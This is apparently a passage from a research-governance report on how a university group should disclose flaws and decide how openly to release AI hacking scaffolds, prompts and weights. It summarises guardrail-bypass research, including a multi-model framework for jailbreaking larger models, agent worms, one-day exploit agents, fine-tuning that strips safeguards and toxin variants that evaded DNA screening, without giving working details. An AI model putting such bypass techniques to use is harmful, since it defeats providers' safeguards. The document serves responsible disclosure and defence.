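Shevlane and Dafoe would leave out of the assessment the popular argument that some other researcher will soon publish the same thing. Every group can say this about every other group, so if they all accept it, they will all publish. EleutherAI also used a different argument, that an equivalent already exists, which a group can check on the day of release.

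### The case for openness

Withholding also does harm, though the harm is harder to see. Davis and colleagues worry that ethics requirements could discourage research on attacks. State hackers and criminal groups don't answer to a review board, and defenders who cannot study attacks may fall further behind them. Kapoor and colleagues point out that some research is impossible with closed models. They cite a study that simulated human behaviour, including toxic speech, which most closed models would have suppressed. Providers also retire closed models, and nobody can then repeat the experiments that used them.

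In *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026) describe their own attack framework, in which several small language models work together to bypass the safeguards of larger ones and look for flaws in software. They considered vetting everyone who asked for the framework, or releasing it in stages, and decided against both "not without reservation".

They give three reasons for releasing the framework without a gate. First, the release adds little risk, because anyone who reads the paper could rebuild the framework with a small model on their own computer. They also cite an episode from June 2026, when Anthropic disabled two of its models to comply with a US export-control order. The order was apparently triggered by a guardrail bypass that got a model to find software flaws, and Anthropic replied that other public models could find the same flaws without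 any bypass. Second, a gate would make independent testing of AI companies' claims depend on the institutions being tested. It would also most hinder poorly funded defenders and regulators, while barely affecting well-funded attackers. Third, they accept that a gate would delay misuse, but argue that defenders also need the framework soon.

The first reason is weaker than it looks. Riegler and colleagues acknowledge elsewhere that an effective scaffold took them months of design work and specialist knowledge, and that scaffolds become commodities once published. A well-funded group could repeat that work, but the release saves a less skilled attacker those months. The Anthropic example concerns different models, and the claim comes from a company that wanted its products back on the market.

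Riegler and colleagues' point about dependence is a good objection to a gate run by AI companies, but a university could run one instead. They plan a small gate of their own, giving the text of the harmful answers that their attacks produced only to researchers who ask for it, because that text adds nothing to the framework's value for defence. This sensibly applies the part-by-part approach. Their strongest objection to a gate is probably the burden on small defenders, because any vetting takes applicants time and puts some of them off. How much this matters depends on how many such defenders would use the framework, which they don't estimate.

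They also argue that the best case for gating is that a developer cannot establish the limit of what other people will get out of a model, so restricting access is a reasonable hedge. The same uncertainty applies to a scaffold, because its users can run it with a different model.

### Allowing for stronger models

An assessment based on today's model can go out of date when users switch to a newer one, as the jump in Cochise's success rate showed. The same pattern appears outside hacking. Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*, built The AI Scientist, a system that runs machine-learning experiments and writes papers about them. They tested it with models released between 2023 and 2025 and had an automated reviewer score the papers. Newer models tended to produce higher-scoring papers, and release date accounted for about half of the variation in scores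 (R² = 0.517). The scores are only a rough guide to scientific quality, but the trend is clear. Lu and colleagues conclude that anyone assessing a technology's impact should consider how it will probably develop.

Happe and colleagues ask whether it is fair to blame a tool's author for what a later model does. They imagine an author who builds in the best available safeguards and a user who then switches to a stronger model that gets around them. They think the author is less to blame if nobody could reasonably have foreseen this, but may still bear some responsibility. However, an author who publishes a scaffold in 2026 can foresee that people will run it with better models, even without knowing which safeguard will fail. The assessment should therefore allow for stronger models. Shevlane and Dafoe similarly suggest judging a paper on model research together with the family of later models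 it leads to.

A stronger model can raise or lower the marginal risk of the release, because it helps attackers who use a simple scaffold or none as well as those who use the group's. Happe and Cito expect agents to need less scaffolding as models improve. In the invented baseline, 2% of attackers succeed without the group's scaffold and 5% succeed with it. If a new model raises these figures to 20% and 21%, successful attacks become far more common, but the scaffold's contribution falls from three percentage points to one. If the figures become 5% and 25%, the contribution rises to 20 points, and the added harm grows from $600,000 to $4 million.

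The group can test whether its scaffold's advantage over a simple one is growing or shrinking by running an older and a newer model in both. If the gap is wider with the newer model, the group should assume that it may widen further. Two models cannot establish a trend, but they give more evidence than one. The group should also test a small open-weight model, because Happe and Cito cite earlier work in which added structure helped smaller models with attacks across several machines. A scaffold may therefore still help attackers who use small open-weight models, which no provider monitors, even after it stops improving the results of the largest models.

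How far ahead to look is a matter of judgement. One or two years is probably enough for a scaffold, since other people will have built better ones by then. A longer period may make sense for weights, because users can keep training them and connect them to new tools.

### Recording the decision

For each part, the record should give the decision, the reasons for it, the baseline the group assumed and the harm the group still expects. Happe and colleagues also want authors to publish a safety review of the scaffold. The review would state which actions the scaffold is designed to block, which it cannot reliably prevent because the model is unpredictable, and what could happen if somebody modifies the code.

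The invented group might write that it compared its scaffold with a simple one on two models, found a small gap that did not widen with the newer model, and decided to publish. The remaining harm would be that unskilled attackers may break into some small firms more easily, and the group cannot warn those firms. The group should also say what would have changed its decision, such as a much wider gap with the newer model. It cannot recall the scaffold if a later model shows that the decision was wrong, but it can repeat the comparison before publishing the next version.

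## Reporting vulnerabilities before publication

The software flaw is the only part of the invented group's release with an outside owner who can patch it, and coordinated disclosure gives that owner time to do so. The alternative is full disclosure, in which the finder publishes at once to force defenders to act. Happe and colleagues report that practitioners argued for full disclosure, while vendors preferred a private report and time to prepare a patch. A private report with a deadline is a compromise that gives a slow vendor some time but doesn't let it postpone publication forever.

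### From discovery to publication

The group should first confirm that the flaw is real. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how well AI systems find and fix software flaws, uses the term "proof of vulnerability" for an input or procedure that shows a flaw is real. The agent's own report is not enough, because the maintainers of cURL and other projects have already received many worthless AI-generated reports. A team member should reproduce the flaw by hand on a clean copy of the software and stop as soon as the proof works.

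The group next needs to find the system's owner. Many companies list a contact in security.txt, a standard file on their website. Others use a bug bounty platform, a service that manages reports and rewards for them. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) found no such channel at 96 (36%) of 264 companies with substantial AI products. If the owner has no channel or doesn't answer, the group can turn to a coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which accepts reports about any company's systems, according to *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). If the owner has a disclosure policy, the group should follow it, as NeurIPS asks its authors to do.

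The private report should give the affected version, the steps that reproduce the flaw and what an attacker could gain from it. It should also state when the group intends to publish and whether anyone else already knows. People who process such reports told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know about publication plans to set priorities, but only two of the 12 reporting systems in the survey include a question about them.

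Lbath and colleagues describe 90 days as the common period for releasing a fix. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) uses the same figure and counts it from the day of the report. The deadline is a convention, so the two sides can agree on another date.

Waiting for months is safe only if nobody else is likely to find the flaw in the meantime. Lbath and colleagues cite an estimate that others rediscover about 5.7% of privately held flaws each year, which at a steady rate is about 1.4% over 90 days. But the research group found this flaw with an agent, and somebody else could point a similar agent at the same product. The number of disclosed vulnerabilities more than doubled in 2026, so the rediscovery rate may well be higher now. A higher rate would favor a shorter deadline, but makers also have more reports to handle. Ninety days still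 seems a sensible default, provided the group tells the maker that it will publish earlier if attacks begin.

The group could publish a description of the vulnerability first, so that users understand why they should update, and hold back its working proof for longer. Lbath and colleagues note that in large organisations, a patch for software on users' machines can take more than six months to reach 90% of those machines.

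Throughout, the group should keep a dated record. For the flaw its agent found, the record might look like this:

| Date in 2026 | Entry |
|---|---|
| 2 March | The agent reports a flaw in a remote-access product. |
| 4 March | A team member reproduces it on a clean installation. |
| 5 March | The group writes to the maker's security contact and proposes to publish on 3 June, 90 days later. |
| 19 March | The maker has not replied. The group asks the CERT Coordination Center for help. |
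| 26 March | The maker confirms the flaw and accepts 3 June. |
| 18 May | The maker sends a draft patch. The group finds that a variant of the flaw still works. |
| 27 May | The maker releases a corrected patch. |
| 3 June | The group publishes the description without the working proof. |
| 1 December | The group publishes the proof, six months after the patch. |

The check on 18 May is worth the effort because fixes can be incomplete. Lbath and colleagues cite a study of 4,080 security fixes in which about 7% failed to remove the flaw completely. If the maker had never replied, the group would still have published on 3 June, leaving out the proof and advising users how to protect themselves. If the maker had needed two more weeks to finish a patch, a short extension would have been reasonable. The rest of the project need not wait, because the group can leave this flaw out of its paper and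 publish earlier.

### Where AI flaws break the pattern

A flaw in the remote-access product concerns only one maker, whereas a guardrail bypass, which gets a model to do what its provider's safeguards are meant to prevent, can work on several companies' models. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers pass reports on to competitors, so the finder has to tell each affected developer. Researchers had repeatedly asked the group where to report flaws that affected several developers, and the answer was often several systems, each with its own form. These forms range from seven fields, on one of OpenAI's, to 53, on the one for MITRE ATLAS, which collects reports of attacks on AI systems.

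The deadline is also harder to manage when several providers receive the report. A provider that finishes early and describes its fix exposes the others, but researchers who wait for the slowest provider may never publish. The best arrangement is probably to set one date for everyone and ask that nobody describe the flaw before then.

Even when a flaw is in a single product, it can be unclear who should fix it. Piao and colleagues point out that many AI applications run on another company's model, so the company that receives the report may be unable to change the part that failed. They want application companies either to forward such reports or to disclose whose models they use.

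It is also harder to tell when a provider has fixed an AI flaw. Google's policy warns that fully mitigating guardrail bypasses may be infeasible, and OpenAI's says that model safety issues "cannot be fixed directly". A provider can retrain the model or add a filter, but this may only make the bypass work less often. Suppose a bypass succeeds in 40 of 50 attempts before the change and in six of 50 afterwards. The success rate has fallen from 80% to 12%, but someone who makes ten independent attempts still has a 72% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.88¹⁰), unless the provider notices and blocks the account. The group should therefore repeat its test many times before and after the change and report both rates.

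Delaying publication for 90 days does not make downloaded copies of an open-weight model any safer. Most software users have a reason to install a security patch because it protects them, but a fix for a guardrail bypass restricts what the user can do, so somebody who wants to misuse the model will keep the old copy. A private report is still useful because companies that run the model as a service can add filters, and the developer can train the next version differently.

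Many reporting programmes exclude model behaviour. Only 48 of the 264 companies that Piao and colleagues studied mention AI flaws in their policies. Eleven policies mention jailbreaks, the common name for guardrail bypasses, and three of those accept them. Fourteen mention prompt injection, and ten of those accept it. Google's policy says that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session, while other companies object that such findings have no measurable effect on security or that nobody can reproduce them consistently.

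Public catalogues also have difficulties with AI models. The best known, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), gives each software flaw an identifier that makers and users can refer to. But a provider can change a hosted model without a version number that users can see, and after a fix nobody outside the provider may be able to reproduce the problem. Longpre and colleagues add that models have no clear line between an exploited and an unexploited state. When a flaw can no longer be reproduced, the record kept by the researchers who found it, with the model's name and the date of each test, may be the only lasting evidence.

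### Whom to notify about what

The group's project could uncover a software flaw, a guardrail bypass and evidence of a dangerous capability in the same month, and each would need to go to a different recipient.

| Finding | Example from the project | Whom to notify | When to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software flaw | The hole in the remote-access product | The maker, or a coordinator if the maker doesn't answer | After the patch or at the deadline |
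| Guardrail bypass | A prompt that gets a commercial model to help where it would normally refuse | Every provider whose model it works on | The general result at the agreed date; the working prompt only if a retest shows that it has largely stopped working |
| Dangerous capability | The fine-tuned model takes over a test network that earlier open-weight models could not | The developer of the base model, and a government body that assesses such risks | After both have had time to respond; the weights need a separate decision |

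Some findings fit two rows. If a prompt makes a company's assistant reveal another customer's files, the group should report it as a software flaw, even though the attack works through the model. Piao and colleagues found that policies accept AI flaws most often, 91% of the time, when the policies describe those flaws by the security goal that fails, such as control over who can read data. The group should therefore begin its report with whose data or account is at risk, then explain the model's behaviour.

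The dangerous capability is the hardest to report because the model isn't malfunctioning. Longpre and colleagues would call it a hazard, a set of conditions that may lead to harm. None of the four developer forms in their survey lists hazards in its scope. Most of the systems that do are databases such as the AI Incident Database, which publishes its reports and is therefore poorly suited to a confidential warning. The group would probably have to write directly to the developer's safety team. It could also approach the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that already tests models for hacking ability. A 90-day deadline has no particular meaning when there is no patch to write, but the developer could use the time to look for misuse of the base model on services it runs.

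### Standard reports and shared channels

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper, called for better ways for outsiders to report flaws in general-purpose AI. Longpre and colleagues, whose team overlaps with that paper's, later put some of its ideas into practice in a reporting system called FLARE-AI. They designed it after consulting 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, between June and August 2025. Following the earlier paper, it accepts reports of every kind of flaw, whether or not the flaw has caused harm or could be exploited deliberately.

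The form begins with three yes-or-no questions: whether harm has already happened, whether someone with bad intentions could use the flaw, and whether the report involves child sexual abuse material. If it does involve such material, the form stops and directs the reporter to the proper authorities, because even possessing the evidence may be a crime. Otherwise, the answers determine which further questions appear. Reporters must fill in six fields and can fill in up to 30.

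Developers told the form's designers that a model's name alone is not enough information. Claude, for example, comes in several versions and modes, and people use it through a website, a programming interface or other companies' products. The form therefore asks which version and mode the reporter used and how they accessed it. It then produces a machine-readable file, which the reporter can either download or have FLARE-AI send to selected developers, government agencies and databases.

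For a bypass that works on three commercial models, the group could fill in one form and send it to all three providers with the same proposed date. It should choose any other recipients carefully, because each extra copy of a report on an unfixed flaw could leak. FLARE-AI reduces the risk of leaks by not storing reports centrally. Security researchers used prototypes to report real flaws, and their comments led to changes in the form. But Longpre and colleagues leave it to future work to measure whether the system leads to more reports or faster fixes.

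*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) proposes coordination centres that would take over more of this work. Recipients would subscribe to tags. Meta, for example, might receive every report about Llama 3.3, and a government agency every report with consequences for cybersecurity. This would help most when the finder doesn't know how far a flaw reaches. Each company would still need someone to read the reports. Piao and colleagues recommend that companies without any reporting channel at least publish an email address.

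### What happens after a report

The evidence is much better for software than for AI models. Lbath and colleagues examined the timelines of about 1,400 coordinated disclosures, along with a decade of public vulnerability records. They found no noticeable change so far in the time from report to fix or from disclosure to attack. This is mildly reassuring, given how many more flaws people disclosed in 2026. Longpre and colleagues cite earlier research showing that disclosure makes companies release patches much faster, which supports setting a deadline.

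For AI models, researchers have mostly studied reporting policies and experiences. Piao and colleagues recount an older case in which researchers told several providers of commercial language-processing models about a weakness. The researchers received little response, and most of the providers had not fixed it at the time. Some companies have since made firmer promises. Of the policies that mention AI, 65% commit the company to a timeline for responding, compared with 31% of the others. Some companies also do more than their policies suggest. Cursor, which makes a programming assistant, has patched AI flaws even though its policy doesn't mention them.

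A promised timeline does not show how fast the company replies. Piao and colleagues read the policies and the FLARE-AI survey compared forms, but neither measured response times. The policies also do not cover the quality of the reply. Piao and colleagues cite several studies in which people who look for software flaws complained of delays, disputes over severity and little feedback.

Researchers who test AI models had similar complaints in 2024, when Longpre et al. summarised informal discussions among themselves and their colleagues. Some companies were far more likely to respond than others, and researchers had a strong impression that knowing OpenAI employees helped them get into its access programmes. Some shared sensitive findings only with close contacts, which kept the findings from the public and made the work harder to reproduce. The discussions left out people whom these obstacles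 had deterred from such research altogether. They also predate several current programmes, but the 2026 survey suggests that at least one problem remains, since many AI researchers still didn't know which reporting channels existed.

A group that has never dealt with a provider should put its proposed publication date in the first message. If it waits for a reply before setting a date, the provider can delay publication by not answering.

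### The legal position of outside testers

A researcher who tests a provider's safeguards may be breaking its terms of service. In 2024, Longpre and colleagues found that the terms of leading AI companies prohibited research into most sensitive flaws. They knew of account suspensions during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. Midjourney repeatedly suspended, without explanation, an artist who was investigating whether its image generator copied existing works. Such suspensions, made without refunds, can soon cost a researcher hundreds of dollars.

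A company could also sue the researchers who found the vulnerability. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets a company sue someone who accesses a computer without authorisation or exceeds the access it has authorised. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act lets it sue someone who circumvents technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. Companies have used the first law against security researchers, but how it applies to attacks on AI models is complicated.

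Official statements have reduced the legal risk but not removed it. The Department of Justice announced in 2022 that it would not prosecute good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. HackerOne, a bug bounty platform, asked the department how this applied to AI. HackerOne's chief legal officer, Ilona Cohen, says that the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research", according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. The US Copyright Office said that some common ways of testing AI don't fall under Section 1201. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law points out that the Office's position gives researchers an argument in court but no exemption, and that other techniques may still expose them to liability.

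In 2024, Longpre and colleagues proposed that companies make two voluntary commitments. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow its disclosure policy. It would treat their work as authorised and waive the terms of service that forbid it. Under a technical safe harbour, it would try not to penalise researchers' accounts, offer an appeal and reinstate anyone it had wrongly suspended. In return, researchers would test only permitted systems, report promptly, leave other people's data alone and normally keep the details confidential for 90 days.

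Meta's and Anthropic's policies then allowed the company alone to judge whether a researcher had acted in good faith. The company should not be the only judge, because a company that dislikes a finding could decide afterwards that the researcher had not deserved protection.

One objection is that criminals would call themselves researchers. Longpre and colleagues reply that protection would depend on what people did, so a criminal's claim to it would fail once somebody examined their conduct. This is convincing for lawsuits, which come afterwards, but less convincing for blocking accounts, because a provider has to decide whether to block suspicious activity while it is still going on. The proposal therefore suggests that universities or nonprofits vouch for researchers in advance, or that independent reviewers hear appeals. A university would be responsible for misuse under its access key,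 so some might refuse to vouch for researchers. Neither commitment would prevent a criminal prosecution, and the wording assumes US law, so a group elsewhere would need its own legal advice.

### What developers had promised by late 2026

AI companies promised the White House in July 2023 that they would encourage outsiders to find and report flaws. Almost a year later, the Federation of American Scientists reported that few had done so. Its assessment may not be independent of the safe-harbour campaign, because it shares much of its wording with a Stanford HAI text whose authors helped write the campaign's open letter of March 2024, which more than 350 people signed. By then, OpenAI had already extended its safe harbour to academic research on model safety after reading a draft of the proposal, but Longpre and colleagues still found the scope ambiguous.

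In 2026 HackerOne published the *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*, standard wording that any company on its platform can adopt. A company that adopts it exempts good-faith research from conflicting terms of service and promises not to sue, even if the researcher bypasses protective measures. If somebody else sues, the company will make it known, if asked, that the research was in good faith. To qualify as acting in good faith, researchers must avoid harm and use what they learn mainly for safety or security. Withholding findings until somebody pays may not qualify. The statement covers most of the legal half of the 2024 proposal, but it doesn't mention account suspensions or appeals, or specify who judges good faith in a dispute.

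OpenAI opened a public Safety Bug Bounty in March 2026 alongside its existing programme for security flaws. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI launches safety bug bounty for AI abuse risks*, reports that it covers risks from agents, exposure of proprietary information, and the integrity of accounts and platforms. OpenAI's staff can move reports between the two programmes. According to SecurityWeek, the company pays up to $7,500 for reports of severe, consistently reproducible problems that include clear recommended remedies. OpenAI excludes general bypasses of its content rules that have no demonstrable effect on safety or abuse, and considers other flaws case by case if they lead directly to harm and have a discrete remedy. These conditions suit software flaws better than bypasses that work only some of the time and have no known remedy.

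In a private programme, OpenAI raised the reward from $25,000 to $50,000 for a universal jailbreak that defeats its set of biosafety tests. From late July 2026, only GPT-5.6 remained in scope. A group whose bypass concerns hacking would not qualify.

Anthropic also has separate channels for security and model safety reports. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) covers the security of its systems and user data, while a dedicated email address takes reports of jailbreaks and other safety issues. Its model safety bounty pays only for bypasses that defeat its Constitutional Classifiers, and researchers have to apply to join. By May 2026, Anthropic (2026) had closed an older HackerOne programme and was directing reporters to a new one. The old programme's record lists HackerOne's safe harbour for security research but leaves the field for the AI version blank, which leaves open whether the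 new programme has adopted the AI version.

CyberScoop reports that Anthropic's disclosure terms ask researchers not to tell the public or any third party about a vulnerability without giving the company notice. The company says it supports researchers' right to publish and only wants to coordinate the timing. A group whose finding affects several providers should therefore tell Anthropic in its first message that it is also informing the other providers.

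None of these promises protects the group from the maker of the remote-access product. HackerOne's statement says that a company can authorise research only on its own systems. For the flaw in that product, the group has to rely on the maker's own policy, if it has one, and on having tested only its own copy of the software.

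## Choosing staged, gated or partial release

The disclosure deadline determines when the hypothetical group may describe the flaw in the remote-access product. The group still has to decide who gets each of the other parts of its release, and in what form.

A release can be partly open, although people often treat open and closed as the only choices. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) calls this a false dichotomy, because a model that anyone can download may still come without its training data, and the risks and benefits depend on exactly which components are public. In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, Solaiman (2023) described six levels of access to a generative model: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted, through a cloud service or programming interface, downloadable, and fully open. University groups need a slightly different list, since they nearly always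 publish a paper and often have code or data to release but no model.

| Release form | What it prevents | What it costs replication | Who maintains it | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper only | Use by people who cannot rebuild the system | Others must rebuild everything, and may get different results | Nobody | A skilled reader rebuilds it |
| Code without sensitive prompts or data | Immediate use of the tested method | Results with substitute prompts may differ | The authors, if they answer requests | Users write their own prompts, or find the originals in another file |
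| Access on request | Anonymous use | Applicants wait, and some never apply | Whoever vets the applicants | An approved user passes on a copy, or requests go unanswered |
| Hosted access | Copying and modification | Outsiders cannot examine the weights | The host, who pays for servers and monitoring | Users get round the safeguards, or the service closes |
| Staged release | Wide use before anyone has studied an earlier stage | Full replication has to wait | The group, which must watch for misuse between stages | Somebody else publishes an equivalent first |
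| Full release | Nothing | Nothing | Nobody has to | The group cannot recall it |

These forms are ordered only roughly by openness. A public website that runs a model reaches more people than a download limited to approved applicants, but its users can do less with the model. Staged release is a schedule that can include several of the other forms. An interviewee in *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) suggested publishing the paper and general architecture first, then letting people use the model through an interface, and releasing the weights last. Different people can also have different access at the same time. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* describes giving outside auditors and testers access to a model before the public, perhaps with permission to fine-tune it.

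### Leaving out prompts and data

In April 2024, researchers at the University of Illinois published *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, a paper about agents that attack software through publicly known flaws. They told OpenAI about their findings before publication. OpenAI asked them not to release their prompts publicly, so they offered to supply the prompts only on request.

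Withholding prompts takes little work, since researchers only have to leave out a few files and answer some emails. But a reader who cannot see the prompts has trouble telling how much of a result came from the model and how much from the instructions. The protection also weakens over time, because a later model may manage the same attack with a much vaguer prompt. The Illinois researchers do not explain in their ethics statement who qualifies for the prompts or when the restriction will end. A student who wants to repeat the experiment in five years may email for the prompts and get no reply.

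*Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) has a better plan for ending the restriction. The preprint describes attacks that spread between agents but leaves out the names and versions of the affected software, the exact text of the attacks and the scripts that carry them out. The researchers had already told the maintainers, and they plan to release the names, more details and their artefacts once mitigations are available or after an agreed date.

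This works because someone can fix the software. Withholding a general attack prompt has no natural end date, but a group can choose one. The hypothetical group could promise to review any withheld prompt after a year and repeat its comparison with a simple scaffold. If a newer model does equally well without the prompt, the group has no reason to keep withholding it.

Other parts of a release can also reveal withheld material. An agent's logs usually include the instructions the model received at the start of each run, so publishing the raw logs usually reveals the prompts. A group should search every file it plans to release for the text it means to withhold.

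### Access on request

The lightest gate is a form in which the user agrees to some rules. As an example of a safeguard for high-risk models, NeurIPS suggests that users might have to adhere to a code of conduct to get access. A form won't stop a criminal, who will simply agree to the rules. A heavier gate checks who the applicants are and what they want to do. This keeps out anonymous users, but someone has to spend time on the checks.

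Meta's release of LLaMA, a family of four language models with 7 to 65 billion parameters, shows how even a stricter gate can fail. Meta announced in *Introducing LLaMA* on 24 February 2023 that it would offer the models under a noncommercial research licence and approve applicants case by case. Applicants could come from universities, government, civil society or industry laboratories. Approved researchers received the weights themselves.

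Within days, somebody posted a download link on the message board 4chan, and the weights spread through file-sharing networks. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* reports that someone proposed adding such a link to Meta's own code repository. A Meta spokesperson acknowledged that some people had tried to circumvent the approval process, but said the company still believed its strategy balanced responsibility and openness. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution thought Meta had ended up in the worst position of all, because the general public still had little access while every malicious actor who looked for the model could get it.

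The restriction continued to affect people who obeyed it. Stanford researchers had built Alpaca, a version of LLaMA that follows instructions. According to *Runaway LLaMA*, they withheld Alpaca's weights while they discussed the matter with Meta, although by then anyone could download LLaMA itself.

Stricter vetting might not have prevented the LLaMA leak, because any approved user can leak a downloadable file. Suppose each user has an independent 1% chance of leaking it within a year, whether carelessly, deliberately or because their computer is hacked. With four users, the chance of at least one leak is about 4% (1 − 0.99⁴). With 100 users it is 63%, and with 500 it is over 99%. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) had already described this trade-off between the number of partners and the risk of a leak. Gated access to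 weights can therefore work for a handful of partners or for a short time, but it is a poor way to serve a whole research field for years.

The models that leaked in 2023 are long out of date, but weights are still just as easy to copy.

### What a gate costs, and who should run it

Data are scarce on how many people apply for access to gated releases, how many are approved, how long they wait and who is refused, although these figures would help anyone designing a gate. When Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley (2023) wrote to Meta about the LLaMA leak, they had to ask how many researchers it had approved and by what criteria. They also asked whether Meta had considered offering the model through an interface or a restricted environment instead.

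OpenAI's experience with GPT-2 gives some idea of the work involved in gated release. While withholding the larger versions from the public, the company gave four research organisations access to them, either under a legal agreement or through a secure interface for generating text. Solaiman and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, report that this took extensive negotiation and that the company did not reach an agreement with every prospective partner. They suggest vetting participants once and then giving them access to several models under the same terms, much as geneticists do when they share data.

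They also warn against letting private sharing put researchers with little computing power at a further disadvantage. Longpre and colleagues' informal discussions suggested that personal contacts may also give some applicants an advantage, and the group controlling access could check for this by recording its decisions. It would need little more than a spreadsheet with the date of each request, the applicant's type of institution and country, the decision and the date of the reply. It could publish the totals once a year without naming anybody, along with any copies it had found elsewhere.

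*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposes that a neutral third party, such as a "staged release board", choose who gets early access to a model. When the developer chooses, testers may fear losing access if they publish something unflattering. A university group that controls access might likewise be slow to answer a rival who wants to check its results.

A biosecurity project led by Microsoft's Eric Horvitz used a third party in this way. Companies that make DNA to order run software that screens for dangerous sequences. According to Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project*, Horvitz began to worry in autumn 2023 that people could use open-source AI tools to redesign toxins so that the software would miss them. His team generated thousands of variants of known toxins, such as ricin, found that some could get past the screening, and then helped to strengthen it. Microsoft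 lists staff of two DNA suppliers, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, among the contributors, so some of the companies that had to fix the problem were already involved. *Science* published the work in October 2025.

Material like this helps people who want to improve the screening and people who want to evade it. The team arranged tiered access, with a third party vetting the applicants. Under tiered access, people who request more sensitive material have to show more about who they are and why they need it, so someone who only wants to check a statistic need not go through the same process as someone who wants the toxin designs.

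*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) would go further and have regulators administer the tiers for advanced AI in general. This might bring consistency, but a small group that wants to publish next month can't wait for regulators to set up the system. The invented group could reasonably start by asking a security researcher from another department, with no stake in the paper, to review applications. The researcher could judge whether an applicant really tests networks professionally but probably couldn't spot a forged passport, so the university's administration should check identities.

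### Hosted access

If the group runs the model on its own servers, users send requests and never receive the weights. This is the main form of what Shevlane called structured access. As *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* summarises the idea, the developer keeps control and can revoke access, which Meta could not do with people who had downloaded LLaMA.

Happe and colleagues recommend restricting hacking models to vetted users, but they don't regard this as secure. Abuse reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google show that attackers get past the protections of hosted models. Happe and colleagues also worry that gatekeepers could limit access unfairly, or that safeguards could stop defenders in an emergency, as happened to Hugging Face.

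A university that hosts a hacking agent also risks having attacks launched from its own network. The safest solution is to let users run the agent only against an isolated copy of the paper's practice network. Sceptical readers could then repeat the experiment, change the prompts and read the logs, but could not attack outside systems.

This would answer the most obvious doubts about the paper, but the agent might still have learned the quirks of one practice network, and readers who cannot run it on another network could not tell. The group could reduce this problem by having its own staff install test networks that readers design.

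Hosting also costs money for as long as it lasts. At an assumed two dollars an hour for a rented processor, keeping one model available around the clock costs about $17,500 a year. Running it only on request, say for 20 hours a week, costs about $2,100. Staffing is probably a bigger problem than the rental bill, because the person in a university group who restarts the system, looks at the logs and answers questions is usually a student who will leave. When the service closes, nobody can repeat experiments that depend on it. The group should announce an end date at the beginning and decide what will happen to the weights after that date.

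### Staged release and GPT-2

OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes during 2019: 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August, and the full model, with about 1.5 billion, in November. Solaiman and colleagues explain that text quality tended to improve with size, so the company could learn from a smaller model before deciding whether to release a larger one. In May, OpenAI also released sample texts from all four sizes, which let outsiders work on detecting the output of models they could not yet run.

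Between stages, OpenAI watched online forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate movements. It found some people discussing misuse, mostly after the first wave of press coverage, but they seemed to know little about machine learning, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. Later there was some discussion of spam and phishing, but no sign that anybody was writing code for it. OpenAI's four partners also studied the model. The Middlebury Institute of International Studies looked at how extremists could use it, the University of Oregon at bias, and the University of Texas at Austin at whether software could detect its output. Researchers at Cornell University examined how people respond to the text and concluded that larger models brought diminishing returns in deceiving readers. This was the most useful kind of finding for a staged release because it helped OpenAI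 judge how much risk the next size would add.

Staging gave OpenAI time to collect this evidence, but it is much harder to tell whether the delay prevented any harm. OpenAI would have seen little misuse if staging had worked, but also if GPT-2 had never been very dangerous. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring forums reveals little about governments and skilled criminal groups, which don't plan in public.

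OpenAI also had only partial control over the delay. Students at the Technical University of Munich and at Brown University independently replicated GPT-2. Connor Leahy in Munich decided against publishing his version after talking to other researchers, but the Brown team published a similar model in August, about three months before OpenAI released its own. OpenAI had been largely unable to find out how far such projects had progressed. Solaiman and colleagues concluded that once OpenAI had described the model and released a small version, keeping the rest secret was no longer a valid strategy, because motivated people could replicate it.

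A group that wants to copy this approach needs to decide in advance what it wants to learn at each stage and what result would make it stop. A release schedule alone is not enough. The group could decide to stop if anybody uses the first version against a real target, or if a newer model makes the system much more effective than it was in the original tests. It also needs somebody to check whether these things have happened. A small university group cannot monitor criminal forums for nine months, but it can read the issues people raise in its code repository and ask a national security agency whether the tool has turned up in attacks.

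OpenAI could release its models from smallest to largest, but a scaffold has no smaller version. The hypothetical group would have to stage its release by audience, for example by giving the scaffold to administrators of small firms two months before anyone else. The head start would help the firms that took part, but the group would learn little about misuse by attackers, who would not be among the testers.

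### Building a safeguard into released weights

A group that publishes weights can still try to make the model less dangerous. Developers usually do this at the end of training, by teaching the model to refuse harmful requests or by suppressing certain knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) reports that attackers who had the weights could consistently undo existing techniques within several hundred steps of fine-tuning.

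O'Brien and colleagues, from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, tried removing hazardous text from the data before training, so that the model would have no hidden knowledge to recover. As a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge about biological weapons, they used facts about viruses and laboratory techniques that are related to weapons but neither secret nor directly usable.

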